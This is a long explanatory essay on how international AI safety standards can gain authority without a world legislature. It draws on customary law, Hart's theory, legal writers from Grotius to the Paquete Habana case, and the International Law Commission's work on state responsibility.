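# Who can declare international AI safety standards when there is no world legislature?

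## What it means to declare a rule when nobody can enact one

International AI safety standards are written rules on how developers should test, secure and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Governments, UN agencies, engineering bodies, research institutes and AI companies all publish such rules, but none of them can legislate for the world. Parliaments make law for their own territory and states can bind themselves by treaty, but no assembly can bind everyone by vote. The international substitute has been declaring bodies, which are people or organizations that cannot legislate but whose published statement of a rule others treat as settling what the rule is. Legal scholars, expert commissions, food-safety committees and clubs of bank regulators have all played this role, some far more successfully than others.

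Suppose a company tests a model under its home country's voluntary process, then offers it to customers in a second country where the law makes testing compulsory. If the regulator there finds the tests inadequate but the home government thinks they were fine, whose standard settles the disagreement?

Countries already differ in roughly this way. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, an overview from November 2026, contrasts a voluntary federal process in the United States with binding duties in California and the European Union. According to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model fail. This leaves open who decides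 what counts as state of the art. Biometric Update also notes that it is unclear whether one jurisdiction would recognise an evaluation done in another.

EU law prevails on EU territory, and a company that wants customers there will comply or stay away. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes an approach that relies on one jurisdiction's rules spilling over into others, under names like the "Brussels Effect" and the "California Effect". But spillover only determines what a company must do to sell in a large market, and it gives neither government a legal reason to accept the other's text.

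### Law without a legislature

When governments disagree about what international law requires, lawyers usually start from Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. It lists what the Court's judges apply: treaties that the disputing states have recognised, "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law", and general principles of law. The judges may also consult court decisions and the teachings of leading scholars as "subsidiary means", which help to find a rule but do not create one. Drafters wrote the list in 1920 for the Court's predecessor, and the International Court of Justice (2019) still treats the first three items as the primary sources. The list does not include legislation. Crawford, in *Sources of International Law*, sees the scattered sources as a sign of how decentralised international law-making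 is.

A treaty would settle the matter between the two countries if both had joined one. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September 2026, but two months later the legislators who support it were still urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. General principles are too abstract to yield a testing protocol, so custom is the only source left on the list.

Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states, formed by general practice that states accept as law. The standard guide to identifying it is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. The Commission requires separate evidence of both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the practice is legally required (or, for some rules, legally permitted).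 Without that belief, even a widespread practice is only a usage, and the Commission calls belief without practice "mere aspiration".

So if forty governments test frontier models before release because it seems prudent, no rule follows. If a hundred and fifty governments sign a declaration that testing is obligatory and then none of them tests anything, no rule follows either. The practice also has to be reasonably consistent. In the *Asylum* case, which the Commission uses as its example, the Court looked at how states had granted diplomatic asylum and found so much contradiction and political expediency that it could discern no settled usage at all. It is hard to see AI testing policy in 2026 doing better. (Lawyers treat the Statute's phrase about custom as an authentic definition and, as Haggenmacher (2021), in *An archaeological look at 'international custom as evidence of a general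 practice'*, observes, have never stopped complaining about its wording.)

Custom leaves an opening for bodies that declare standards. Under the United Nations guidance, a lawyer may start with a written text that supposedly expresses a widespread legal conviction, then check whether practice corresponds to it. A published standard can therefore become law if states start to act on it and eventually regard it as binding, but the publisher controls only the publication. The conduct of private actors does not count as practice that forms custom, so even if every AI company ran the same adversarial test before every release, this would not create a customary rule. Private conduct may still help in assessing what states do.

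Most of what anyone publishes about AI safety is soft law, meaning written norms such as codes, principles and standards that are meant to guide conduct but aren't legally binding. A state harmed by a breach of soft law has no legal claim, as it would if the rule were binding, though its complaint may still carry some weight. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, use the term broadly enough to include insurers' conditions for coverage, where those who ignore the norm can't get insurance. They also point out that states can use soft law to try out commitments before making them formal. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, was not legally binding at first.

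Anyone can write soft law, and no rule ranks one text above another. The Beijing AI Principles resemble other sets of AI principles but have "harmony" where the others have "human rights". Wallach and colleagues think such differences may be harmless within a country but cause confusion once AI systems cross a border.

### Hart on the missing legislature

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the classic account of a legal order without a legislature in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He distinguished primary rules, which impose duties, from secondary rules, which govern how people identify, change and apply the primary ones. A community could live by primary rules alone, he thought, but it would have no way to change them deliberately and no agency to decide finally who had broken them. It would also be unable to resolve doubts about what the rules are, because it would have no authoritative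 text and no "official whose declarations on this point are authoritative". Hart thought international law was much like this. He considered it law, but he thought its rules formed a set rather than a system, because no basic rule supplied general criteria for telling which rules belonged to it.

Hart's remedy for the doubts bears directly on AI standards. The crucial step is acknowledging the written rules as the proper way to settle a doubt, rather than writing them down. Hart called a rule to that effect a rule of recognition, and in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the sixth chapter of the book, he lists what it may point to, including legislation and "general declarations of specified persons." So in principle a community can settle its doubts without a parliament by agreeing whose word to take.

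Philosophers have harshly criticized Hart's chapter on international law. Lefkowitz (2017) defends it in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?* He interprets Hart as saying that international law has little division of labour, with few specialists whose job is to identify, alter, apply and enforce the rules on everyone's behalf. Mehrdad Payandeh, one of the critics Lefkowitz answers, would rather ask whether international structures effectively perform a legislature's functions, whatever their form.

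States can use treaties to change their own duties, but not everyone's. In *International Law: System or Set?*, a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Ahmad Haque imagines that all states came to accept that any treaty ratified by two-thirds of them bound the rest. They would then have general legislation without a standing legislature. Haque also notes that a study group of the International Law Commission concluded in 2006, contrary to Hart, that international law is a system. Who is right about the label matters little for frontier AI, because there is no international legislator either way. It is more useful to pursue Payandeh's question of whether something else can do a legislator's job.

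### Three acts that go by one name

People who "declare a standard" may be doing any of three quite different things.

Someone who declares a rule may be reporting one that already exists. Whether that report is true depends on evidence of what states do and believe. According to *International AI Institutions*, many international lawyers argue that technology-neutral rules on human rights or state responsibility already cover AI, and that states should recognise this. This approach is attractive because nobody has to consent to anything new, which also gives a drafter who wants a new rule a reason to write as if it were an old one.

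A declaration may instead propose a rule, in which case there is no existing rule for it to describe correctly or incorrectly. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with 22 signatories, which proposes mandatory testing before deployment. The signatories want testing to be mandatory, but the call does not itself oblige any developer to test. Its effect depends heavily on who accepts it, and the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign.

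Declaring a rule can also mean specifying the technical means of meeting a duty that already exists. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, has a group that writes security standards, and its work items on AI agents rose from eight to 25 in a year. Such standards can define how an agent proves its identity and what records it must keep, but according to Biometric Update, they cannot determine who must implement them, who inspects, or what happens to those who fail.

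Specifying technical details can also involve policy decisions, however. Engineers can work out how to run an adversarial test, but how often a model may fail it and still go on sale depends on how much risk the public should bear, and a committee can decide that by putting a number in an annex. One document can easily contain reports in its preamble, proposals in its articles and specifications in its annexes, all in the same confident tone, so readers have to work out which of these each sentence is.

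### Where the authority comes from

One reason to defer to a text that its writers had no power to enact is their expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is an especially clear example. The institute says it does not wish to mandate requirements. It draws on three years of experience testing frontier models and hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal standards. Developers will use the practices if they find this experience persuasive, but they are free to ignore them.

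A second ground is a mandate from states. The International Law Commission began work on how to identify customary international law in 2012, after the UN General Assembly had taken note of the topic, and appointed a special rapporteur to lead the work. Foreign ministries are more likely to read a text written under an official mandate than one from a private group. But a mandate to draft rules doesn't include the power to make them binding, and drafting bodies rarely claim that it does.

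The third is incorporation by reference, in which a law or treaty gives legal effect to a text that an outside body wrote. The outside body needs no legal authority of its own, because the law or treaty supplies it. The AI Act's phrase about the state of the art is loosely similar, since it directs companies to outside methods without naming any. The text has this legal effect only within the jurisdiction of the law that refers to it, or among the parties to the treaty.

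A rule can also gain authority when those who must comply accept it. Article 38(1) is the best example. It is worded as an instruction to one court, but lawyers everywhere use it as the list of sources of international law. According to a passage that Mejía-Lemos places at the head of the chapter *Custom and the Regulation of 'the Sources of International Law'*, the article could not have made those sources valid, and it is authoritative because it reflects what states do. Its authority therefore depends on states going along with it. They need not be convinced by a text to accept it, since people sometimes adopt one just because each expects the others to. Theorists call such a text a focal point.

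A text backed only by expertise is good advice, and each of the other grounds adds to its authority. If experts write a text on a mandate from states, a treaty then refers to it, and companies already follow it, the text works almost like law, though it is not formally law.

### States sign, companies build

Even a valid rule of international law may not bind the companies that develop AI, because international law mainly binds states. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and only if they consent, whether case by case, in a treaty or in a standing declaration. OpenAI could neither sue nor be sued there. Yet the conduct that AI safety standards cover happens mostly inside companies. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published by Business Standard in November 2026, found that developers such as OpenAI, Google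 DeepMind and Anthropic still did much of the testing. An international rule therefore has to bind a state first and then reach companies through that state's own law. A government can sign an agreement and never pass that law, or it can decline to sign. If the United States declines, the rule will not reach a large part of the industry.

National law can affect AI use worldwide without a treaty. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide for 18 days. State law can also have effects abroad. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law will have consequences for AI governance around the world.

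Others try to skip the first stage and address the companies directly. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how anyone would enforce the call.

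Companies can also write the rules themselves. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026), OpenAI calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. A week later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, covered a reported plan for a body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police their own industry. Companies readily accept rules they wrote, but outsiders will reasonably wonder what was left out.

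This suggests several questions about any declared standard, whether it comes from a seventeenth-century jurist or a consortium of AI companies. Who declared it, and were they reporting, proposing or specifying? Who, if anyone, gave them the job, and how did they choose the wording? What gave the text effect once it was published? Who resisted it, and what consequences did they face?

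## Legal writers, from Grotius to the International Court of Justice

Private authors were among the first to declare rules of international law. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch lawyer, published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625, and Emer de Vattel, a Swiss diplomat, published *The Law of Nations* in 1758. Neither man could bind any government, but governments read their books closely. In 1775 Benjamin Franklin thanked a friend in the Netherlands for copies of Vattel's book and told him that members of the Continental Congress were continually using the one he had kept.

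These writers sometimes had a stake in the rules they proposed. Grotius's earlier book *The Free Sea* (1609), which argued that no state could own the ocean, began as a chapter of a defence he wrote for the Dutch East India Company after it captured a Portuguese ship. People now have a similar worry about AI companies drafting their own rules.

Courts relied on the writers too. In 1819 the US Congress made piracy punishable by death and left its definition to the law of nations, a crude form of incorporation by reference. Thomas Smith, charged under the act, objected a year later that this did not define the crime. Justice Joseph Story filled a footnote many pages long with extracts from Grotius and others, and concluded that they all treated robbery at sea as piracy. Justice Livingston dissented because he thought Congress should have put the definition in the statute instead of sending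 sailors to look for it in learned treatises.

According to Sivakumaran, in *The Influence of Teachings of Publicists on the Development of International Law*, nineteenth-century judgments were full of references to the founding authors. *The ILC Study on Teachings as Subsidiary Means*, an essay by Zammit Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi on the International Law Commission's recent work, recounts how Lassa Oppenheim, himself the author of a leading treatise, explained this influence in 1908. Many rules were unwritten, and no international court could define and apply them with authority, so the writers had "to take the place of the judges". On this account, their authority came less from any special wisdom than from the lack of an international court, and one would expect it to shrink once such a court existed.

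### The fishing boats

On 25 April 1898, early in the Spanish-American War, a US gunboat captured the *Paquete Habana*, a fishing sloop with a crew of three. The crew had been fishing off western Cuba for twenty-five days, and nobody had told them about the war or the American blockade. Two days later another US ship captured the *Lola*, a fishing schooner with a crew of six. The Navy took both boats to Key West, where a federal court condemned them as prize of war, meaning enemy property that a captor may lawfully take. The judge was not satisfied that fishing boats were exempt from capture "without any ordinance, treaty or proclamation". The boats sold at auction for $490 and $800.

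The appeal became *The Paquete Habana* (1900), in which the U.S. Supreme Court made the most famous judicial statement about legal writers. Justice Horace Gray, writing for six of the nine justices, had to decide whether the boats were protected by a rule that nobody had enacted.

He started with what states had done. He complained that no single book collected the instances, so he traced them himself, beginning with orders that Henry IV of England issued in 1403 and 1406 to protect French fishermen. In 1521 the Emperor Charles V and Francis I of France agreed, in the middle of a war, to let each other's subjects fish for herring. Louis XVI ordered his navy to leave English fishermen alone in 1779. The United States promised in a 1785 treaty with Prussia not to molest unarmed fishermen, and its squadron on Mexico's east coast spared fishing boats in 1846. Japan exempted them when it went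 to war with China in 1894.

States did not always exempt coastal fishermen from capture. France dropped the practice in 1681 because, according to a French commentator, its enemies kept carrying off French fishermen while their own fished in safety. Britain ordered its ships to seize French and Dutch fishing boats in 1798, revoked the order in 1800, restored it in January 1801 and revoked it again that March. It still insisted that the exemption was a concession and not something it had agreed to. But Gray found no government that had denied the exemption to honest coastal fishermen since British orders of 1806 and 1810.

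The government's lawyers relied heavily on a 1798 judgment by the English admiralty judge Lord Stowell. He had condemned a small Dutch fishing vessel and called the habit of sparing such boats "a rule of comity only, and not of legal decision", comity being courtesy between nations. Gray replied that a hundred years was ample time for a courtesy to become law, if civilized nations generally assented. He also quoted an earlier decision of his own court on the law of the sea, which held that "no statute of one or two nations can create obligations for the world". Under that decision, a rule that began as one state's order could still bind everyone once it was generally accepted. Supporters of the "Brussels Effect" would need roughly this kind of acceptance for EU rules on AI, which those rules have not yet gained.

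Gray turned to the treatises only after this. Where no treaty, statute, executive act or judicial decision controls, he wrote, courts look to the customs of nations and consult jurists' works as evidence of them. He added that courts use these works for "trustworthy evidence of what the law really is", not for a jurist's theories about what it should be.

To explain why writers deserve this trust, Gray quoted the American jurist Henry Wheaton, who called them witnesses to the usages of nations. Wheaton thought their testimony gained weight each time statesmen invoked it and each year that no government contradicted it. Gray then reviewed more than a dozen treatises from France, Germany, Argentina, the Netherlands, Austria, Spain, Portugal, Italy and England. Nearly all supported the exemption, although two English writers hesitated to call it a settled rule.

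He checked his witnesses as well. Wheaton himself had written in 1815 that the custom had fallen into disuse, which Gray thought the facts hardly justified even then. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo had accused British ships of destroying poor people's fisheries during the Crimean War. Gray set against this the reports of British naval officers, who described large establishments supplying the Russian army. (That version also happened to suit his conclusion better.)

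Several of these writers had official ties. One was a captain in the Austrian navy who published his manual under an admiral's auspices. Another was a Spanish official whose treatise became a textbook in Spain's naval schools by royal order. A book that a navy uses to train its officers is fairly good evidence of what that navy thinks it must do, even if its author was a mediocre scholar.

Gray concluded that the captures were unlawful and ordered the United States to hand over the proceeds and pay damages, which the justices later limited to compensation. The rule he declared covered only unarmed coastal boats bringing in fresh fish, not whalers, cod ships or boats that helped the enemy. Military necessity could override it, and courts had to apply it only when there was no treaty or other public act of their own government on the matter.

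Chief Justice Fuller dissented, joined by two other justices. He thought that sparing fishing boats was "an act of grace, and not a matter of right", which the President could extend or withhold. He doubted that any universal law of the sea could exist without Britain's agreement. Two French writers cited by the majority, Ortolan and De Boeck, had conceded that the custom was not general enough to make an absolute rule. Fuller saw no need to review "the speculations and repetitions of the writers", whose "lucubrations may be persuasive, but are not authoritative".

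The "repetitions" objection is stronger than it looks, because a judge who counts agreeing authors without checking the original records may be counting one author several times. No government publication of the time included the Navy's 1846 instruction to leave Mexican fishing boats alone. Ortolan reported the practice in 1853, and Calvo, De Boeck and the English writer Hall reported it later, so the four books may amount to only one piece of evidence. Counsel checked the Navy Department's records and found that the story was true.

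Fuller still cited writers who agreed with him. He relied on lectures by the late Freeman Snow, who had denied that the exemption was a rule of international law. Like the other side, Fuller preferred authors with government backing, and he gave Snow's lectures extra weight because the Navy had published them.

Gray's method depends on past practice. He had five centuries of orders, treaties and seizures, and the writers helped him find and interpret them. Someone who writes in 2026 that international law requires developers to test frontier models before release has very little practice to report. A judge following Gray would have to treat most of that claim, however learned its author, as speculation about what the law ought to be.

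### "The most highly qualified publicists"

Twenty years after the fishing-boat case, the committee of jurists that drafted Article 38 gave writers a formal place in international adjudication. Paragraph 1(d) directs judges to consult, as "subsidiary means" of determining the law, both court decisions and the teachings of "the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations". A publicist here is a writer on public law.

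Sivakumaran found in the committee's minutes that the drafters used "authors", "writers", "jurists" and "publicists" interchangeably during the debates. They agreed on "writers", but their own drafting committee then changed it to "publicists", while the French text had *publicistes* throughout. Nobody explained what the term covered. One member, Albert de Lapradelle, did mention the Institut de Droit International, a learned society, which suggests that a group might qualify as well as an individual.

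The committee members argued harder about what the writings were for. The Italian member, Arturo Ricci-Busatti, emphatically denied that writers' opinions could be a source of law for the Court to apply. The committee's president, Baron Descamps, wanted to keep them but described them, along with court decisions, as aids to interpretation. The word "subsidiary" is compatible with both positions, because it lets judges consult writers without giving writers the power to make rules. It leaves open how much a judge may learn from them.

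Article 38 also gives no test for who is "most highly qualified", and no guidance for a judge who finds the best writers divided. Roman law had answered both questions. Judges in the Roman Empire faced centuries of juristic writing, much of it contradictory. In 426 the court of the young western emperor Valentinian III issued a constitution, now called the Law of Citations, which named five jurists whose opinions counted: Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Modestinus and Gaius. Other jurists whom these five had cited also counted if a comparison of manuscripts confirmed the text. If the authorities disagreed, the judge had to follow the majority. If they divided equally, Papinian's view prevailed, and the judge could choose for himself only if Papinian had not addressed the question.

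So Roman judges could settle a legal question by counting the listed writers' opinions. This is very close to what Hart meant by a rule of recognition that points to the declarations of specified persons, and it shows that a legal system can work this way. But the list had legal force because Valentinian's government could legislate, and nobody can legislate for the world. The list also tied the law to the opinions of men who had been dead for well over a century. That may be tolerable for the law of inheritance, but a list of approved authors on frontier AI would probably be out of date almost immediately.

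### Counting citations

There is no official list, but one can look at whom the judges cite. Charles Chernor Jalloh, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on subsidiary means, did this for the International Court of Justice. The Court rarely cites scholars. When it does, Zammit Borda and colleagues report from his work, it tends to return to the same small group. The ten writers it cites most are all men from Western states, and the top forty include only one author from the Global South. Other international tribunals do somewhat better, but they too draw mainly on Western legal traditions and a few languages. The essay also refers readers to Sondre Torp Helmersen's 2021 book on how the Court uses teachings.

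These figures are better evidence of whom the Court acknowledges than of who influences it. Sivakumaran quotes the standard explanation from a leading textbook, first written by Ian Brownlie and later revised by James Crawford. It says that the judges draft their judgments collectively and want to avoid causing offence by naming some writers and not others. Individual judges cite writers much more freely in separate and dissenting opinions, as do lawyers in their pleadings. A low count in the judgments therefore might mean that the judges ignore scholars, or only that they avoid naming them.

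The more common view is still that legal writers have less influence than they once did. This follows from Oppenheim's explanation that writers stood in for judges when there were none. Courts now exist and have produced a large body of case law, and lawyers have better ways than treatises to discover state practice. The view seems right for subjects on which courts have ruled often, because a lawyer who can cite a dozen judgments on a point has little reason to start with Vattel.

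The rival view is that legal writers still have influence that citation counts miss, and Sivakumaran gives some persuasive examples. In 1966 the International Law Association, a private society, adopted the Helsinki Rules on the use of international rivers. The Rules influenced a 1975 declaration by the states of the lower Mekong and a southern African protocol of 1995, and they contributed to the work behind a UN convention. Individuals can have this kind of effect too. A group of experts writing a manual on naval warfare based its treatment of exclusion zones largely on one article by William Fenrick. British and Canadian military manuals then drew heavily on the group's text, so a naval officer could be following Fenrick's ideas without having heard of him.

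Fenrick was a member of that group, however, so his article had an unusually good advocate there. Examples of success refute the claim that writers no longer matter, because they show that writers can still shape the law without a court's help. But they can't show how often private texts are forgotten.

Where no court has ruled, writers can still fill the gap that Oppenheim described. In the International Law Commission's debates, members gave as examples fields at an early stage of development, treaties with no tribunal of their own and new legal issues on which no international court has ruled. Frontier AI fits this description well. However, writers have the least practice to report in the same fields where they have the most scope.

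### Finding the law or helping to make it

Gray's distinction between what the law is and what an author wishes it were depends on the assumption that the two can be clearly separated. Zammit Borda and colleagues call those who share this assumption legalists, who believe that the rule already exists and a treatise only reveals it. Constructivists think that determining a rule always involves choices of interpretation, some of them political or ethical, and that writers supply the concepts judges use to make those choices. Poland's delegate took something like the second view in the General Assembly's legal committee, placing the determination of law somewhere between interpreting it and forming it. Jalloh tried to avoid taking sides, maintaining that interpretation and determination were distinct but admitting that the distinction "is far easier in theory than it is in practice".

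The fishing-boat case supports the constructivists more than its famous passage suggests. Gray and Fuller considered the same history, but Gray treated the British seizures as interruptions of a rule, while Fuller took them as signs that there was no rule. The records could not establish whether a century was long enough for courtesy to become law, so Gray had to decide. The treatises helped him because their writers had already arranged centuries of scattered orders into a story about a humane custom and its occasional lapses.

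But this does not mean that writers can make law by describing it attractively. If the treatises Gray cited had all praised an exemption that every navy ignored, there would have been no practice for them to be evidence of. Writers can influence how judges interpret the record of practice, but much less when that record is clear.

If writers help to shape the law in this way, it matters a good deal which ones the judges read. Portugal worried that the views of some could become universal. One member of the Commission thought that such deep inequality in whose views count undermined the legitimacy of international law. Some members noted that even the word "publicists" in Article 38 can still suggest male authors in certain languages.

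### The Commission's new criteria

The International Law Commission has tried to turn these concerns into guidance, and its text on writers is the closest thing to a modern Law of Citations. The Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) contains thirteen draft conclusions, which its Drafting Committee provisionally adopted in May 2025.

The draft adopts Ricci-Busatti's position by stating that subsidiary means "are not a source of international law". It also drops "the most highly qualified publicists" and refers only to teachings. Under the draft, teachings deserve particular attention when they reflect the coinciding views of people competent in international law from the world's various legal systems and regions. Fuller's point about repetition applies here too, since people can agree because they studied the same books.

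In place of a list of names, the draft gives six criteria for how much weight a text deserves:

- how representative it is
- the quality of its reasoning
- the expertise of those involved
- how far they agree
- how states and others have received it
- the body's mandate, if it has one

The list is open-ended, with no ranking and no tie-break. If a brilliantly argued treatise by one professor conflicts with a dull consensus text by forty, Roman judges could have counted the writers on each side, but a judge who follows the draft must weigh reasoning against agreement without being told which matters more. The judge is therefore free to prefer the professor. A commission without legislative power probably could not have offered more guidance.

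The whole Commission adopted all thirteen conclusions on first reading on 27 April 2026, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). It worked through the accompanying commentaries from 21 to 23 July and adopted its full annual report a week later. The General Assembly's legal committee began debating that report on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Governments normally have a chance to comment before the Commission takes up a text for a second and final reading, so the criteria could still change.

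The first criterion, representativeness, is the most disputed. Under the draft, readers should assess it by considering diversity of gender, language, region and legal system. Zammit Borda and colleagues also want more diversity, but they think representativeness fits scholars badly if it means only geographic and linguistic balance. A scholar does not represent a country as a diplomat does, and a treatise persuades by its argument. They would read the criterion more broadly, as a reason for judges to engage with different ways of thinking about law rather than just cite a few foreign scholars.

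They are right that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on its author's nationality. But nationality can matter when a writer is cited as evidence of state practice. Someone who reads only English and French will miss much of what other governments have done, and a panel of such people will miss the same things. Gray therefore had good reason to collect treatises from so many maritime countries. For the same reason, apart from fairness, it would be useful to draw on writers from many regions to support a claim about what states generally do on AI.

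The draft treats bodies of experts who serve in their personal capacity separately from ordinary teachings. Their works "may serve" as subsidiary means, and judges should consider the body's methods, how it chose its members and how many of them are competent in international law. Most groups now writing AI standards would have trouble with that last test. A court could sensibly defer to a panel of machine-learning engineers on whether its tests of a model work, but would have much less reason to defer to the panel on whether international law requires anyone to run them.

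## The International Law Commission and the rules on state responsibility

The International Law Commission has no power to legislate, but international courts cite its texts more readily than they cite professors. The UN General Assembly created the Commission in 1947 and elects its members, who are legal experts and sit as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments. Some scholars call this kind of organization a state-empowered body. States set it up, choose its members and give it a task, but they don't promise to follow what it writes.

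The International Law Commission's *About the Commission* divides the body's work into codification and progressive development. Codification is "the more precise formulation and systematization of rules" in fields that already have extensive state practice. Progressive development means proposing new rules by drafting treaties on subjects that international law does not yet regulate, or where practice has not developed the law far enough. The Commission acknowledges that most of its topics involve both.

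The Commission appoints one member as special rapporteur for each topic, who studies the subject and proposes draft articles in a series of reports. The members debate these, a drafting committee settles the wording, and the Commission adds a commentary explaining each article. After the Commission adopts a complete text on first reading, governments send comments. The rapporteur then proposes changes, and the members review the whole text again on second reading. The members may vote, but Bodansky and Crook write in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* that the members generally look for consensus.

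The Commission sends its finished draft to the General Assembly with a recommendation. It can suggest that the Assembly do nothing, take note of the report or adopt it, recommend the draft to states as the basis for a treaty, or call a conference to conclude one. None of these steps makes the draft binding law, and even a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

### Forty-six years of drafting

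The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility are probably the Commission's best-known text after its articles on the law of treaties. They cover when someone's conduct counts as a state's own, what excuses a breach of an international obligation, and what the state owes after a breach.

A League of Nations conference had already tried and failed to codify the rules on state responsibility in 1930. European and North American governments wanted an international standard for the treatment of foreigners, while others, mostly Latin American, thought foreigners were entitled only to the treatment that nationals received. The Commission's first rapporteur on state responsibility, F.V. García-Amador of Cuba, returned to the treatment of foreigners in 1956 and wrote six reports on it. After a heated debate in 1957, the Commission never discussed his proposals in detail.

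In 1963, Roberto Ago of Italy suggested leaving out the question of what states must do and stating only the general consequences of failing to do it. He called the rules on these consequences secondary rules, as opposed to the primary rules that govern how states behave. Hart used the term "secondary rules" differently. Ago's approach let the Commission write about breaches of any obligation without first settling what governments owed to foreign investors. Bodansky and Crook think this gave it "a politically safe space" to work in.

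The articles are a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear, because Ago left out primary rules to get agreement. A duty to test frontier models before release would be a primary rule.

The Commission worked slowly even on a safe subject. It adopted 35 articles under Ago and only five in the seven years under his successor, Willem Riphagen. It completed the first reading in 1996, under Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz. The fifth and last rapporteur was James Crawford, who later revised Brownlie's textbook. To finish, the Commission dropped much of what had divided it, including an article on state crimes and a section on settling disputes. It adopted 59 articles on second reading on 31 May 2001, as Pellet recounts, and completed its work on them that August.

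Bodansky and Crook find the articles highly polished but "sometimes abstract and thin". Under Article 1, every internationally wrongful act of a state makes that state responsible. Article 2 defines a wrongful act as conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations, and Article 12 defines a breach as conduct that does not conform to the obligation. These definitions are nearly circular, but other provisions, such as those on attribution and excuses, are much more specific.

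The Commission finished the articles on state responsibility forty-six years after appointing the first rapporteur on the topic. At that pace, a commission on frontier AI that started in 2026 would finish in 2072. David Caron, an American international lawyer, suggests in the notes to *The ILC Articles on State Responsibility* (Caron, 2002) that the Commission may be the wrong forum for fields that change quickly.

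### Necessity on the Danube

One article had become influential long before the others were finished. According to the International Law Commission's guide to its work, Ago proposed a rule on necessity in 1980, and the drafting committee adopted it that year as draft Article 33. The rule lets a state argue that it had to break an obligation to protect itself from something worse.

The draft allowed the excuse only if the breach was the state's only means of protecting an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation was owed. A state could not use the excuse if it had contributed to the emergency, or if the obligation came from a peremptory norm (a rule that allows no exceptions) or from a treaty that ruled out the excuse.

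Hungary relied on this rule in a dispute over a dam. It had agreed in a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, but it suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it. Among other things, Hungary feared for the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity" before the International Court of Justice, where Slovakia had taken Czechoslovakia's place.

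The resulting judgment, *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), shows how much authority an unfinished draft can acquire. Both governments agreed that the International Court of Justice should judge the plea by the criteria in draft Article 33, although the Commission could still have changed them on second reading. The Court used the criteria and declared that the relevant ones "reflect customary international law".

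Justice Gray reviewed five centuries of orders and treaties before he announced a custom about fishing boats. The judges in The Hague, by contrast, quoted the Commission's draft and commentary at length but did not survey state practice themselves. This is partly because the parties agreed, so neither gave the Court a reason to look further. But a finding of customary law also affects other states, which had no chance to argue about it.

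Hungary still lost. The Court, again relying on the Commission's commentary, accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain in 1989 to count as imminent. Hungary could also have purified river water for Budapest or added gravel to the river below the dam to limit erosion. Hungary had also contributed to the situation. In February 1989 it signed a protocol to speed up the works, and three months later it began suspending them.

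The judges declined to decide which side had the better science. They held that mere fear of a possible peril was not enough, although a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. A government that broke a treaty to block a foreign AI model and pleaded necessity would face the same test. It would probably fail if its own experts could say only that a disaster was possible.

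Necessity became Article 25 when the Commission finished its second reading. The text in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is very close to the 1980 draft. "Only means" became "only way", and the Commission added that the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community as a whole. A lawyer can now cite both the Commission and the Court for the rule on necessity, but they are less independent than they look because the Court took its conditions from the Commission.

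### Taking note, again and again

In December 2001 the General Assembly took note of the articles, annexed them to its resolution and commended them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption or other appropriate action". The Commission had asked for roughly this, and had suggested that the Assembly consider a treaty conference later. Some had proposed that the Assembly instead endorse the articles in a non-binding declaration. One objection, according to the Commission's report, which Caron quotes in his notes, was that the Assembly would probably insist on substantial amendments first.

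The UN General Assembly still has not decided whether to turn the articles into a treaty. It commended them again in 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013 and 2016, and in 2025 its legal committee set up a working group to examine the question "with a view to taking a decision". The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarises that year's debate. Supporters of a treaty argued that negotiations would let all states take part as equals, make the law more certain and allow them to add procedures for settling disputes. Opponents feared that negotiations would upset the balance of the text and expose disagreements that the articles had helped to contain. Several thought a treaty unnecessary, and some said the articles already largely reflected customary law.

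The Assembly has still not made a decision. It adopted its latest resolution on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, and will return to the question in 2028. It also encouraged governments to hold an informal commemoration of the articles' twenty-fifth anniversary.

### Caron's paradox

Caron argued in 2002 that the articles could have more influence as a Commission text than as a multilateral treaty. If so, they may not have lost authority even though governments have declined to adopt them for a quarter of a century.

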